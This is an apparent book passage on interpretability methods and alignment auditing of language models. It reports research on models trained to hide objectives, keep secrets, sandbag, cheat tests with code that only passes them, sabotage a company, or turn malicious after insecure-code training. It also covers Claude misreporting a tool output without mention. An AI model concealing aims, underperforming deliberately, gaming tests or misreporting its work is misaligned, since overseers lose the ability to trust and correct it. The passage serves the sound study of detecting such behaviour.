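Features do not always correspond to the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the word's uses, and larger sets of features tended to divide those uses more finely.

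### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not explain how they produce an answer. To propose an explanation, Ameisen and colleagues build a substitute model in which the features take over the work of the MLPs. The substitute can differ from the original, so for each prompt they add correction terms that make its output match exactly. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

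effect of *s* on *t* = activity of *s* × strength of the connection from *s* to *t*

An attribution graph is a map of these effects, from the words of the prompt to one token of the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes those that matter least to the output. With the usual settings, this leaves about a tenth of the features and correction terms and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand to make a diagram a person can follow.

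### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Claude could have worked out the state and then recalled its capital, or it could have memorised the completion from a similar sentence.

The graph suggested that the model did some of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital city. Together, these two groups activated features for saying "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

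Because the graph describes the substitute model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features, then tested the hypothesis by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capital of some other state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

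The researchers found the features for California by analysing the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, which changed Claude's answer to "Sacramento".

If Claude had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, interfering with the Texas features might have made no difference or produced nonsense, but it would be very surprising to get the capital of California. The swap is therefore strong evidence that these features help determine which capital Claude names, and it meets Woodward's criterion for causal dependence.

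The swap does not show that Claude depends on the Texas step alone, since the shortcut may also contribute. It also leaves some doubt about what the features represent. One of the "Texas" features was active in text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with where Dallas is. The experiment covers only one sentence, so Claude might use the shortcut more if the question were worded differently.

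Interventions can also push a model into states it would not normally enter. Lindsey and colleagues needed stronger changes to swap in places that were not US states. In another experiment, to make Claude give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, they had to make the synonym features six times as active as in an ordinary request for a synonym. An intervention this strong shows what the features can do, but they may do something different at their usual level of activity.

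### Planning a rhyme

The team also used interventions to show that Claude had chosen "rabbit" before starting a line of verse. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break after "grab it". Suppressing these features and activating "green" at the line break changed the last word of the next line, but doing the same at other positions in the first line did not, which shows that the choice was made at the line break.

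The planned word also affected the words that led up to it. Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the features for "rabbit" helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with an animal. In 25 other poems chosen at random, inserting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made Claude end the next line with that word 70% of the time.

A reader could not tell from the finished poem that Claude had planned the rhyme, because a model that improvised until the last word might write the same line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Claude did not plan or the method missed the plan, so the finding does not mean that Claude always plans its rhymes.

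### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so the Dallas and rabbit examples show that such mechanisms exist in Claude but are not a representative sample of how it works.

One reason for the failures is that the substitute model is a poor copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model, using tokens it had predicted correctly but not very confidently. Without the corrections for each prompt, their best substitute gave the same most likely token as the original in only half the cases. With the corrections, the output always matches, but the substitute may still produce it in a different way. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but grew less alike in later layers.

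The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced Claude's answer, B, to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it did not show how Claude identified 1945 as correct, because that part of the computation took place in the attention heads.

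In other cases, the correction terms hide the explanation. Claude refused a request for a program that steals passwords, even though the capitals and spelling had been scrambled to disguise the request. Nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was a correction term, which nobody can interpret, so the researchers could not find out how Claude had recognised what the user wanted.

These methods also take a lot of work. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can often spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, though checking it by intervention can take longer. Each graph explains a single token, so at one hour per graph, a 300-token reply would take 300 hours. Most of those tokens would not be worth explaining, but someone would still have to choose which ones to study.

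The gaps matter most to people who want to use these tools to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problems with their method would be only modest evidence that a model was not dangerous, because there is a significant chance they would have missed the problem.

### What a label adds

A diagram with boxes marked "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" is easy to follow, which can make people feel they understand more than they do. Much of its clarity comes from the reader's own knowledge of Texas. Each label comes from a researcher who looked at some passages and thought of a word for what they had in common.

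Even careful researchers can mislabel a feature. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that was often active just before a number ending in 5, and they took it to represent sums that end in 5. It actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Both descriptions fit many of the same examples, but only the original one implies that the feature would also be active for 12 + 23.

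The researchers could correct this mistake because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request a model might refuse, so a wrong label on a feature related to refusals could go uncorrected for much longer. Ameisen and colleagues make this point about their own work.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered how little they knew about zippers when they had to explain them. Researchers can test their understanding of a feature in a similar way, by using its label to predict when the feature will be active on new text and what will change when they suppress it. This test is useful because a label can sound convincing even when the predictions based on it are wrong.

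### Tools that put activations into words

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), sparse features and attribution graphs have taught researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". An activation decoder avoids this difficulty by describing activations in ordinary language.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a decoder from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the other tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards them for accurate recovery, which the researchers measure as

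variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than guessing the average activation every time. The decoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the couplet about the carrot to Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than the one in the original study, the decoder's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. To check this, they edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", and converted both the original and edited texts back into activations. Adding the difference to Claude's activations made it write about a mouse or a house instead, but only about half the time.

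The decoder also helped when nobody knew what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian. The decoder's text suggested that the model was already representing the user as a native Russian speaker before the message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found some.

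But many of the decoder's statements are false. It described sentences that were not in the prompt, and when given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a source the passage did not mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which describes experiments from the summer of 2026, Anthropic's decoder for Opus 4.6 was right in 64% of its claims about a text's theme but only 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. They tested this advice on claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is thinking may be more reliable than those, or less.

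A decoder's description can be false even when the activation can be accurately recovered from it. In the same experiments from summer 2026, a team trained two decoders for Qwen 2.5 7B, one starting from sensible descriptions of texts and the other from deliberately false ones. The decoders scored almost the same on recovering activations (0.70 and 0.68), but a separate model judged 7.6% of the first decoder's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. One likely reason the recovery scores were so close is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and this word carries much of the information needed to recover the activation. The experiment used a small model and less training data than Anthropic did, so the percentages may not apply to larger decoders.

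*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a different problem with similar decoders, which are themselves language models with their own knowledge. In a controlled test, a decoder that had knowledge the target model lacked made up answers from that knowledge. The activations also contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt, so a decoder could comment on what the user wrote without revealing anything about what the model did with it.

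Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the decoder as a source of hypotheses. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 a calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The decoder's text suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer itself, and an attribution graph supported this. The text also mentioned deception, but only at the point where Claude gave its answer, and someone who read only that part could have reached a more alarming conclusion. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

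### When several explanations fit

Behavioural evidence often fits several mechanisms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside a network settles which one is right. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

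Méloux and colleagues tried two common research strategies. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that can do the whole task alone, and then work out what each neuron in it does. They found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each had several consistent interpretations. The other strategy is to start with a possible algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its steps. They tried two algorithms, and each matched perfectly in several different places.

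This is another case of non-identifiability, and it is more troubling because matching an algorithm to neurons already involves interventions. The researchers change a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, then check that the outputs agree. Incompatible explanations passed this test perfectly. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is little evidence to separate the explanations, and training a network on more varied tasks might rule out more of them. But a larger network also has far more parts in which to find a match.

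Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about the same model. European law requires the providers of some AI systems to document how those systems work, and this documentation would be of little use if it depended on who wrote it. Mahale tested GPT-2 small on a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. He varied seven choices an analyst must make, including how to disable parts of the network and how to measure the effect, and took every option from published software.

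This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers, and how many components took part. The probability that two combinations disagree is

1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of combinations and *n* is the number that produced a particular statement. It came to 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41% of the total, credited a large number of components centred in the early layers. The next, with 28%, credited a small number centred in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their connections.

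Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at their layers, the disagreement fell to 27%, against 38% for circuits chosen at random. So the method finds something real, but analysts can still contradict each other about where in the network a behaviour comes from. Mahale stresses that he studied one small model and one task. His result is a good reason to ask how a published circuit would have differed if the researchers had made other reasonable choices. It doesn't cast doubt on the Dallas swap, which was judged by its effect on the output.

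### Trying the methods on a known machine

In the 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a computer chip whose workings engineers know completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling some of them stopped only one of the games. Each of these transistors performs a tiny step, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need and the others do not. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that she had found the Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the picture, though controlling brightness was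 not their function. The methods found many patterns but did not explain how the chip processes information.

This is a serious warning for interpretability, because disabling a transistor does have a real effect. A part can affect a behaviour even if producing that behaviour isn't its function. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 affects the dates Claude gives for journal articles, and somebody who had studied only citations might have called it a citation feature.

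The Dallas experiment is a stricter test of an explanation than the transistor experiment. Breaking a part shows only that something depends on it, whereas the swap required the researchers to predict what Claude would output instead. Researchers have also fully explained a few small networks, such as one that learned modular addition by representing numbers as waves. Nobody can yet run a test like Jonas and Kording's on a large language model, because there is no complete description of one to compare the results with.

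### Whether internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that research on internals cannot replace the study of behaviour, using belief as their example. A lawyer may treat her client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. Philosophers call this acceptance. The accepted statement guides what she says in court, just as a belief would, and it has to fit with the other things she says. To find out whether she believes it, we have to see how she acts in other situations, such as when she chooses someone to look after her children.

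A probe that finds a "truth" direction in a model's activations might have found the model's beliefs, or only what the model accepts for the purposes of the conversation. Friedman and Duede conclude that no probe of the usual kind could distinguish the two. To do that, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes, and see whether the model still treated the statement as true. Friedman and Duede compare this to neuroscience, where recordings of brain cells explain little unless somebody has carefully described the behaviour the cells are supposed to produce.

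This argument is convincing for words such as "belief", "desire" and "deception", which describe how something behaves over many situations. It applies less to the claim that Claude represents Texas as a step towards answering "Austin", which is about one computation and does not depend on a theory of belief. But the evidence that persuades us of this claim is still behavioural, because it is the change in Claude's output to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as their most important check, partly because their way of intervening guarantees some of the expected effects on other features.

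Defenders of interpretability can reply that interventions rule out explanations that observing ordinary behaviour cannot. The two calculators give the same answers, but changing one entry in the first one's table spoils a single sum, while damaging the part of the second that carries the 1 spoils many, so someone who makes these changes can tell them apart. Interventions can eliminate many bad explanations, but the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied show that more than one explanation can remain.

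Another reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique or complete if it serves a stated purpose. Méloux and colleagues discuss this as a pragmatic option, in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. The decoder's account of the Russian replies met this standard because it led the researchers to the faulty training data, whether or not it correctly described everything else in Claude's activations. The standard is much harder to meet when the purpose is to show that a model has no dangerous aims, because those aims could be in the part that nobody has explained.

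### Full reverse engineering or useful tools

Interpretability researchers disagree about which of these purposes to pursue. Some want to reverse-engineer networks by recovering their learned algorithms as completely as possible. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended this aim in late 2025, citing progress in finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful. Earlier that year, Lindsey and colleagues made a related argument for examining models with as few assumptions as possible, since researchers can't test for a mechanism they haven't thought of. Anthropic's researchers, for example, set out to show that Claude did not plan its rhymes and found that it did.

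Around the same time as Gao's defence, Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. They now choose concrete safety problems, try simple methods first, and judge their work by measurable progress. They would count a probe that reliably detects harmful requests as a success even if nobody could explain the rest of the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) similarly present their decoder as a convenient tool for auditing models and treat its output as something for other methods to confirm. Friedman and Duede (2026) would go further, starting with behaviour in varied, realistic settings and using internal methods as support.

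The disagreement depends partly on whether a large network has a description simple enough for people to understand. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in simple contexts. If faithfully describing how a model processes one sentence requires an enormous graph, a complete description of the model may be no easier to understand than its weights. The best argument for still pursuing a fuller understanding is that useful tools are most likely to fail where researchers' assumptions are wrong, and only a fuller understanding would reveal which assumptions those are. No one has yet fully explained a large model or developed a partial method that reliably finds every serious problem.

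### The methods and the five tests

The five tests that separated the driver from the mechanic also separate these methods.

| Method | Predicting familiar cases | Predicting unfamiliar cases | Saying what a behaviour depends on | Changing it by altering what produces it | Telling a true explanation from a plausible false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Good, for the property they detect | Uncertain; an early truth probe failed on negation | No | Not by themselves | Weak |
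| Sparse features | Little help | Little help | Suggest candidates | Identify parts to alter | Weak; labels can mislead |
| Attribution graphs | For one prompt at a time | Weak | Propose a specific answer | Show where to intervene | Weak until someone tests them |
| Interventions | Not their purpose | Partly; the California swap is an example | Strong, for the cases tested | Strong, though sometimes at unnatural strengths | The best of the five, but rivals can remain |
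| Activation decoders | Some help with themes | Uncertain | Suggest answers, many of them false | About half the time for the rhyme | Weak without other evidence |

Anyone who has asked Claude for a hundred couplets could probably predict its next one better than any of these methods. The methods do better on tests that involve altering the network, mostly because of interventions.

Interpretability methods are less suited to explaining how a model came to be the way it is. Suppressing the features that promote "testament" might show how a finished model chooses the word, but not which stage of training produced the habit. To learn that, researchers would have to look beyond the finished network, as Anthropic's researchers did when they searched the training data after Claude began answering in Russian.

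## Conversation and inspection tried on the same models

Jonas and Kording could test the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip because engineers already knew how the chip worked. Nobody understands a whole large language model that well, but researchers can train a model to have one particular habit or aim. They usually also train it not to admit this, then ask investigators to work out what is wrong with it. Researchers call this exercise an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other animals.

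### One model and four teams

Samuel Marks and a large team, mostly at Anthropic, ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted an aim involving reward models, which score an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first trained a model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these errors, and finally trained it not to reveal this. The finished model tended to write what a faulty reward model would score highly, whether or not this suited the user. It also exploited errors that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim.

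Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included sparse features, attempts to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the aim.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as access to the network, so the result is not clear evidence for inspection. The training data is a record of what the developers taught the model, not part of the network, and anyone who comes across a document in it about reward models and chocolate has most of the answer. The teams may also have differed in skill, and nobody can repeat the game with people who already know the solution.

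AI agents can start afresh each time, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how they did at the same game. In one attempt, an agent used internal tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Single agents uncovered the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. They tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Internal tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on other models.

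### Fifty-six models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on many more models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about laws to regulate AI. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other. Each combination produced one model, for a total of 56.

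The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every attempt. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Simple questioning tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Questioning tools with a second model to write many varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
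| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools in the study used only text. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. With the stronger training, they lowered success by nearly 4 percentage points. The best questioning tools helped more than the internal tools even where the internal tools helped most.

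Two of the behaviours show how the tools could help. The first was scepticism about AI regulation, which ordinary chat revealed in only 1 of 16 attempts on one model. With sparse features, the investigator found it in 8 of 16, because features related to governance and regulation suggested a subject to ask about. The investigator found it in 14 with an activation decoder and in 15 with each of two questioning tools. The second behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. No internal tool helped, but a questioning tool produced text about invented users who worked at Anthropic. By following this up, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

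The investigator sometimes reached the wrong answer despite good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. Sparse features pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Summaries of its conversations described this, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. The changes meant to increase honesty made models confess to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

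In AuditBench, plain chat succeeded in about a third of attempts and did very well on behaviours that appear in most replies, which is some encouragement for the fluent user. The researchers had planted a strong concern for animal welfare in four versions of one model, and plain chat found it in 60 of 64 attempts. But the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. It was also a language model working for a short time, so the results do not show what a person would notice over several months.

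### Secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with models that kept a secret. One gave hints about a secret word without stating it, another followed coded instructions, and a third answered as though it knew whether the user was a man or a woman. All three usually refused to reveal their secrets when asked directly. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret.

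The best questioning methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the coded instructions and the user's gender. Internal methods also improved the guesses, but by less. No method worked well on the secret word in this test, though some combinations did better later.

The researchers also took internal readings from the original models, which had not learned any secrets. These readings generally did not help, so the useful information came from the training and not from the guesser's own ideas about what a secret might be. Cywiński and colleagues think internal methods did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. The secret may then be inactive, and a tool that reads activations would miss it. On ordinary questions, where the model had to use what it knew, internal methods improved the guesses in most cases.

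### When the explanation is false

The questioning methods in these experiments worked because the models could describe what they had learned. But a model might give a confident, false account of itself. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) varied how models explained their decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten details. Each model followed a hidden rule based on one to four of these details. A third of the models were trained to explain their decisions truthfully, a third were not trained to explain them, and a third were trained to cite a false rule based on entirely different details.

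An investigator saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict others. The table gives its accuracy with various kinds of extra information.

| Extra information | Models with true explanations | Models with no trained explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| The best internal tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
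| Sparse features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model was the best method when its explanation was true, but worse than not asking when the explanation was false. The best internal tool helped about equally in both cases. An investigator who can only converse with a model has no such tool and may not know whether the model's explanation is true.

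Most of the internal tools added almost nothing. The best one estimates how strongly the decision responds to each detail of the input. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a detail was part of the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in this tool's scores. It explained only 2% for the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely next words, while 47% depended on which detail was being scored. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had represented a detail, such as the car's colour, and not whether that detail affected the decision.

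*Pando* also includes a proof about how much an internal tool can add to conversation:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information the tool adds about the model's decision, beyond what the observed decisions, the explanation and the new case already provide. If *I* is zero, the tool cannot improve the best possible prediction. So a tool that seems to reveal a model's secret may add nothing if a question would have revealed it too. A fair test therefore compares the tool with good questioning rather than with none.

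These models had only 2 billion weights, and real behaviour seldom follows a rule about ten labelled details. Even so, when the rule used four details, every method was 57% to 61% accurate, which is close to guessing.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators had to find which models were deliberately performing below their ability. They used both conversation and internal probes but classified only one of five models correctly. This was because questioning misled them and the probes, though more promising, also raised false alarms about harmless quirks.

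### How far planted behaviours stand for natural ones

Developers mostly want to find behaviours that nobody planted. Those may come from months of training on many kinds of data, whereas a model organism usually gets its behaviour from brief training on one subject. Such training can leave an obvious mark in the activations, which makes internal tools look better than they are. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier version of their study, where internal methods were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They corrected it by mixing in ten times as many unrelated training examples.

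Narrow training can also make tools for inspecting a model's internals look worse. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the original training had damaged them. The models scored 86% as high as the unaltered model on general chat, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from normal reasoning. When the researchers planted the same rules by direct preference optimization, the models recovered much of what they had lost. The logit lens also tended to become more useful on the models whose general abilities improved most. In a separate set of 19 models, the success of the logit lens correlated with general knowledge at 0.76.

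Questioning tools can also benefit from how a model was trained. In AuditBench, one of them reached 86.6% success on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool, including this one, improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 points. Average success across all tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, so how the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as which tool they used to look for it.

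We therefore can't use these results to estimate a success rate for natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The comparisons show that investigators can learn a great deal from text alone, so an internal tool has to be tested against skilful questioning before anyone credits it with a discovery.

### A change that nobody planted

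Emergent misalignment, in which models turned malicious after training on insecure code, is closer to a natural case. Jan Betley and colleagues, who published the finding in 2025, had trained the models to write insecure code, not to be malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that they discovered the effect by accident.

The main experiment retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. On a selection of open-ended questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original gave none. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that was presented as educational.

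Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers how surprising they would find each of a long list of possible results. The list mixed real results with invented ones, so the researchers could not claim in hindsight to have known all along. They rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. The survey was informal, and rating a result as surprising is not quite the same as failing to predict it. Still, these researchers knew a lot about language models, and many had presumably used them a great deal. Neither their expertise nor their experience led them to expect the effects of training a model on a few thousand pieces of bad code.

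Researchers discovered the effect from behaviour alone, by asking the retrained model unrelated questions and comparing its answers with those of other models. The effect depended on more than the code, since the same flaws did not cause it when they were presented as part of a lesson. These comparisons could not show what had changed in the network.

### What had changed inside

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the change by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after the training, using 2.1 million sparse features. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased, took the top 1,000, and strengthened them one at a time in the original model to see which produced misaligned answers. They then suppressed the features that did in the retrained models to see whether misaligned answers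 became rarer.

Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful was usually active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Several of the other features related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

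The OpenAI team's explanation is close to that of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who propose that training on bad answers strengthens malicious characters the network learned to imitate in pretraining. They left open why the network should resemble a malicious programmer and not a careless beginner. The OpenAI team found some evidence on this point, since the strongest features included ones for villains and sarcastic speakers but none for beginners.

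The team also produced the effect without code, by training models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. After the training on cars, a model asked for quick ways to make money suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. When the team trained reasoning models to give bad answers, some referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Anyone who could read that reasoning could see this evidence without internal tools.

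Watching the toxic persona feature could have warned a developer of misalignment before the behavioural test did. The team trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The test first registered misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the test score was still 0%.

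The change was easy to reverse, but this owed less to the internal explanation. Suppressing the features worked while the model was running, but further training was a more lasting remedy. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Anyone able to retrain the model could have tried this without knowing about the features.

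The OpenAI researchers also point out that their task was unusually simple. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and how to produce it, and they could compare the model just before and just after a short period of training. When they ranked the features without using the questions that revealed the misalignment, the most important ones were still in the top 100. But someone would have had to recognise their importance, and the team did not show that it could do this for a behaviour nobody had noticed.

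### Later support and later doubts

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Strengthening single features made up to 62% of answers misaligned, and suppressing them returned retrained models almost to normal. To find out where the features came from, they searched a million web documents of the kind used in pretraining. The documents most closely connected with the features often told stories about villains and domination. This supports the part of the explanation about pretraining, which neither conversation nor the finished model's activations could establish.

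The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first showed the same rapid recovery, but most of it depended on the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go back and forth between misaligned and normal behaviour. The experiments also gave only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of the change. This is a reason not to assume that one feature will give a reliable warning in every model, though it doesn't refute the steering experiments at OpenAI.

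*Position* (2026) argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence. It reports that after models were trained on harmless preferences, 5.88% and 4.52% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.01% in an earlier study that trained on bad code. Either a villainous character is not the only cause of the effect, or the test counts some answers as misaligned that are merely strange.

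*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) suggests that part of the trouble comes from using a single misalignment rate. Two models can have similar rates and behave badly in different ways, and a model that has simply become less capable can look misaligned. The OpenAI team had seen a similar difference between models trained on insecure code, which more often expressed a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice, which more often gave harmful advice. An internal explanation of "misalignment" will be unclear if the behaviour it is supposed to explain is described unclearly.

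### Both kinds of evidence before a release

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the assessment Anthropic usually reports in a system card, the document published with a new model, would detect a seriously misaligned model. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not accuse either of the two normal ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs in concealment, so this was an easier test than AuditBench.

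Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, used both behavioural and internal evidence to study the same problems. One problem was that the model sometimes misreported a tool's output, as it did with the calculator. Comparing the tool's output with Claude's reply showed the error, but not whether Claude had misread the number, preferred its own answer or set out to mislead the user.

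Internal evidence favoured the second explanation, and in the case of the Russian replies, the researchers used it to work out where in the training data to look. In both cases, somebody first had to notice the odd behaviour, and the researchers could find out how often it happened or whether a correction had worked only by testing behaviour further.
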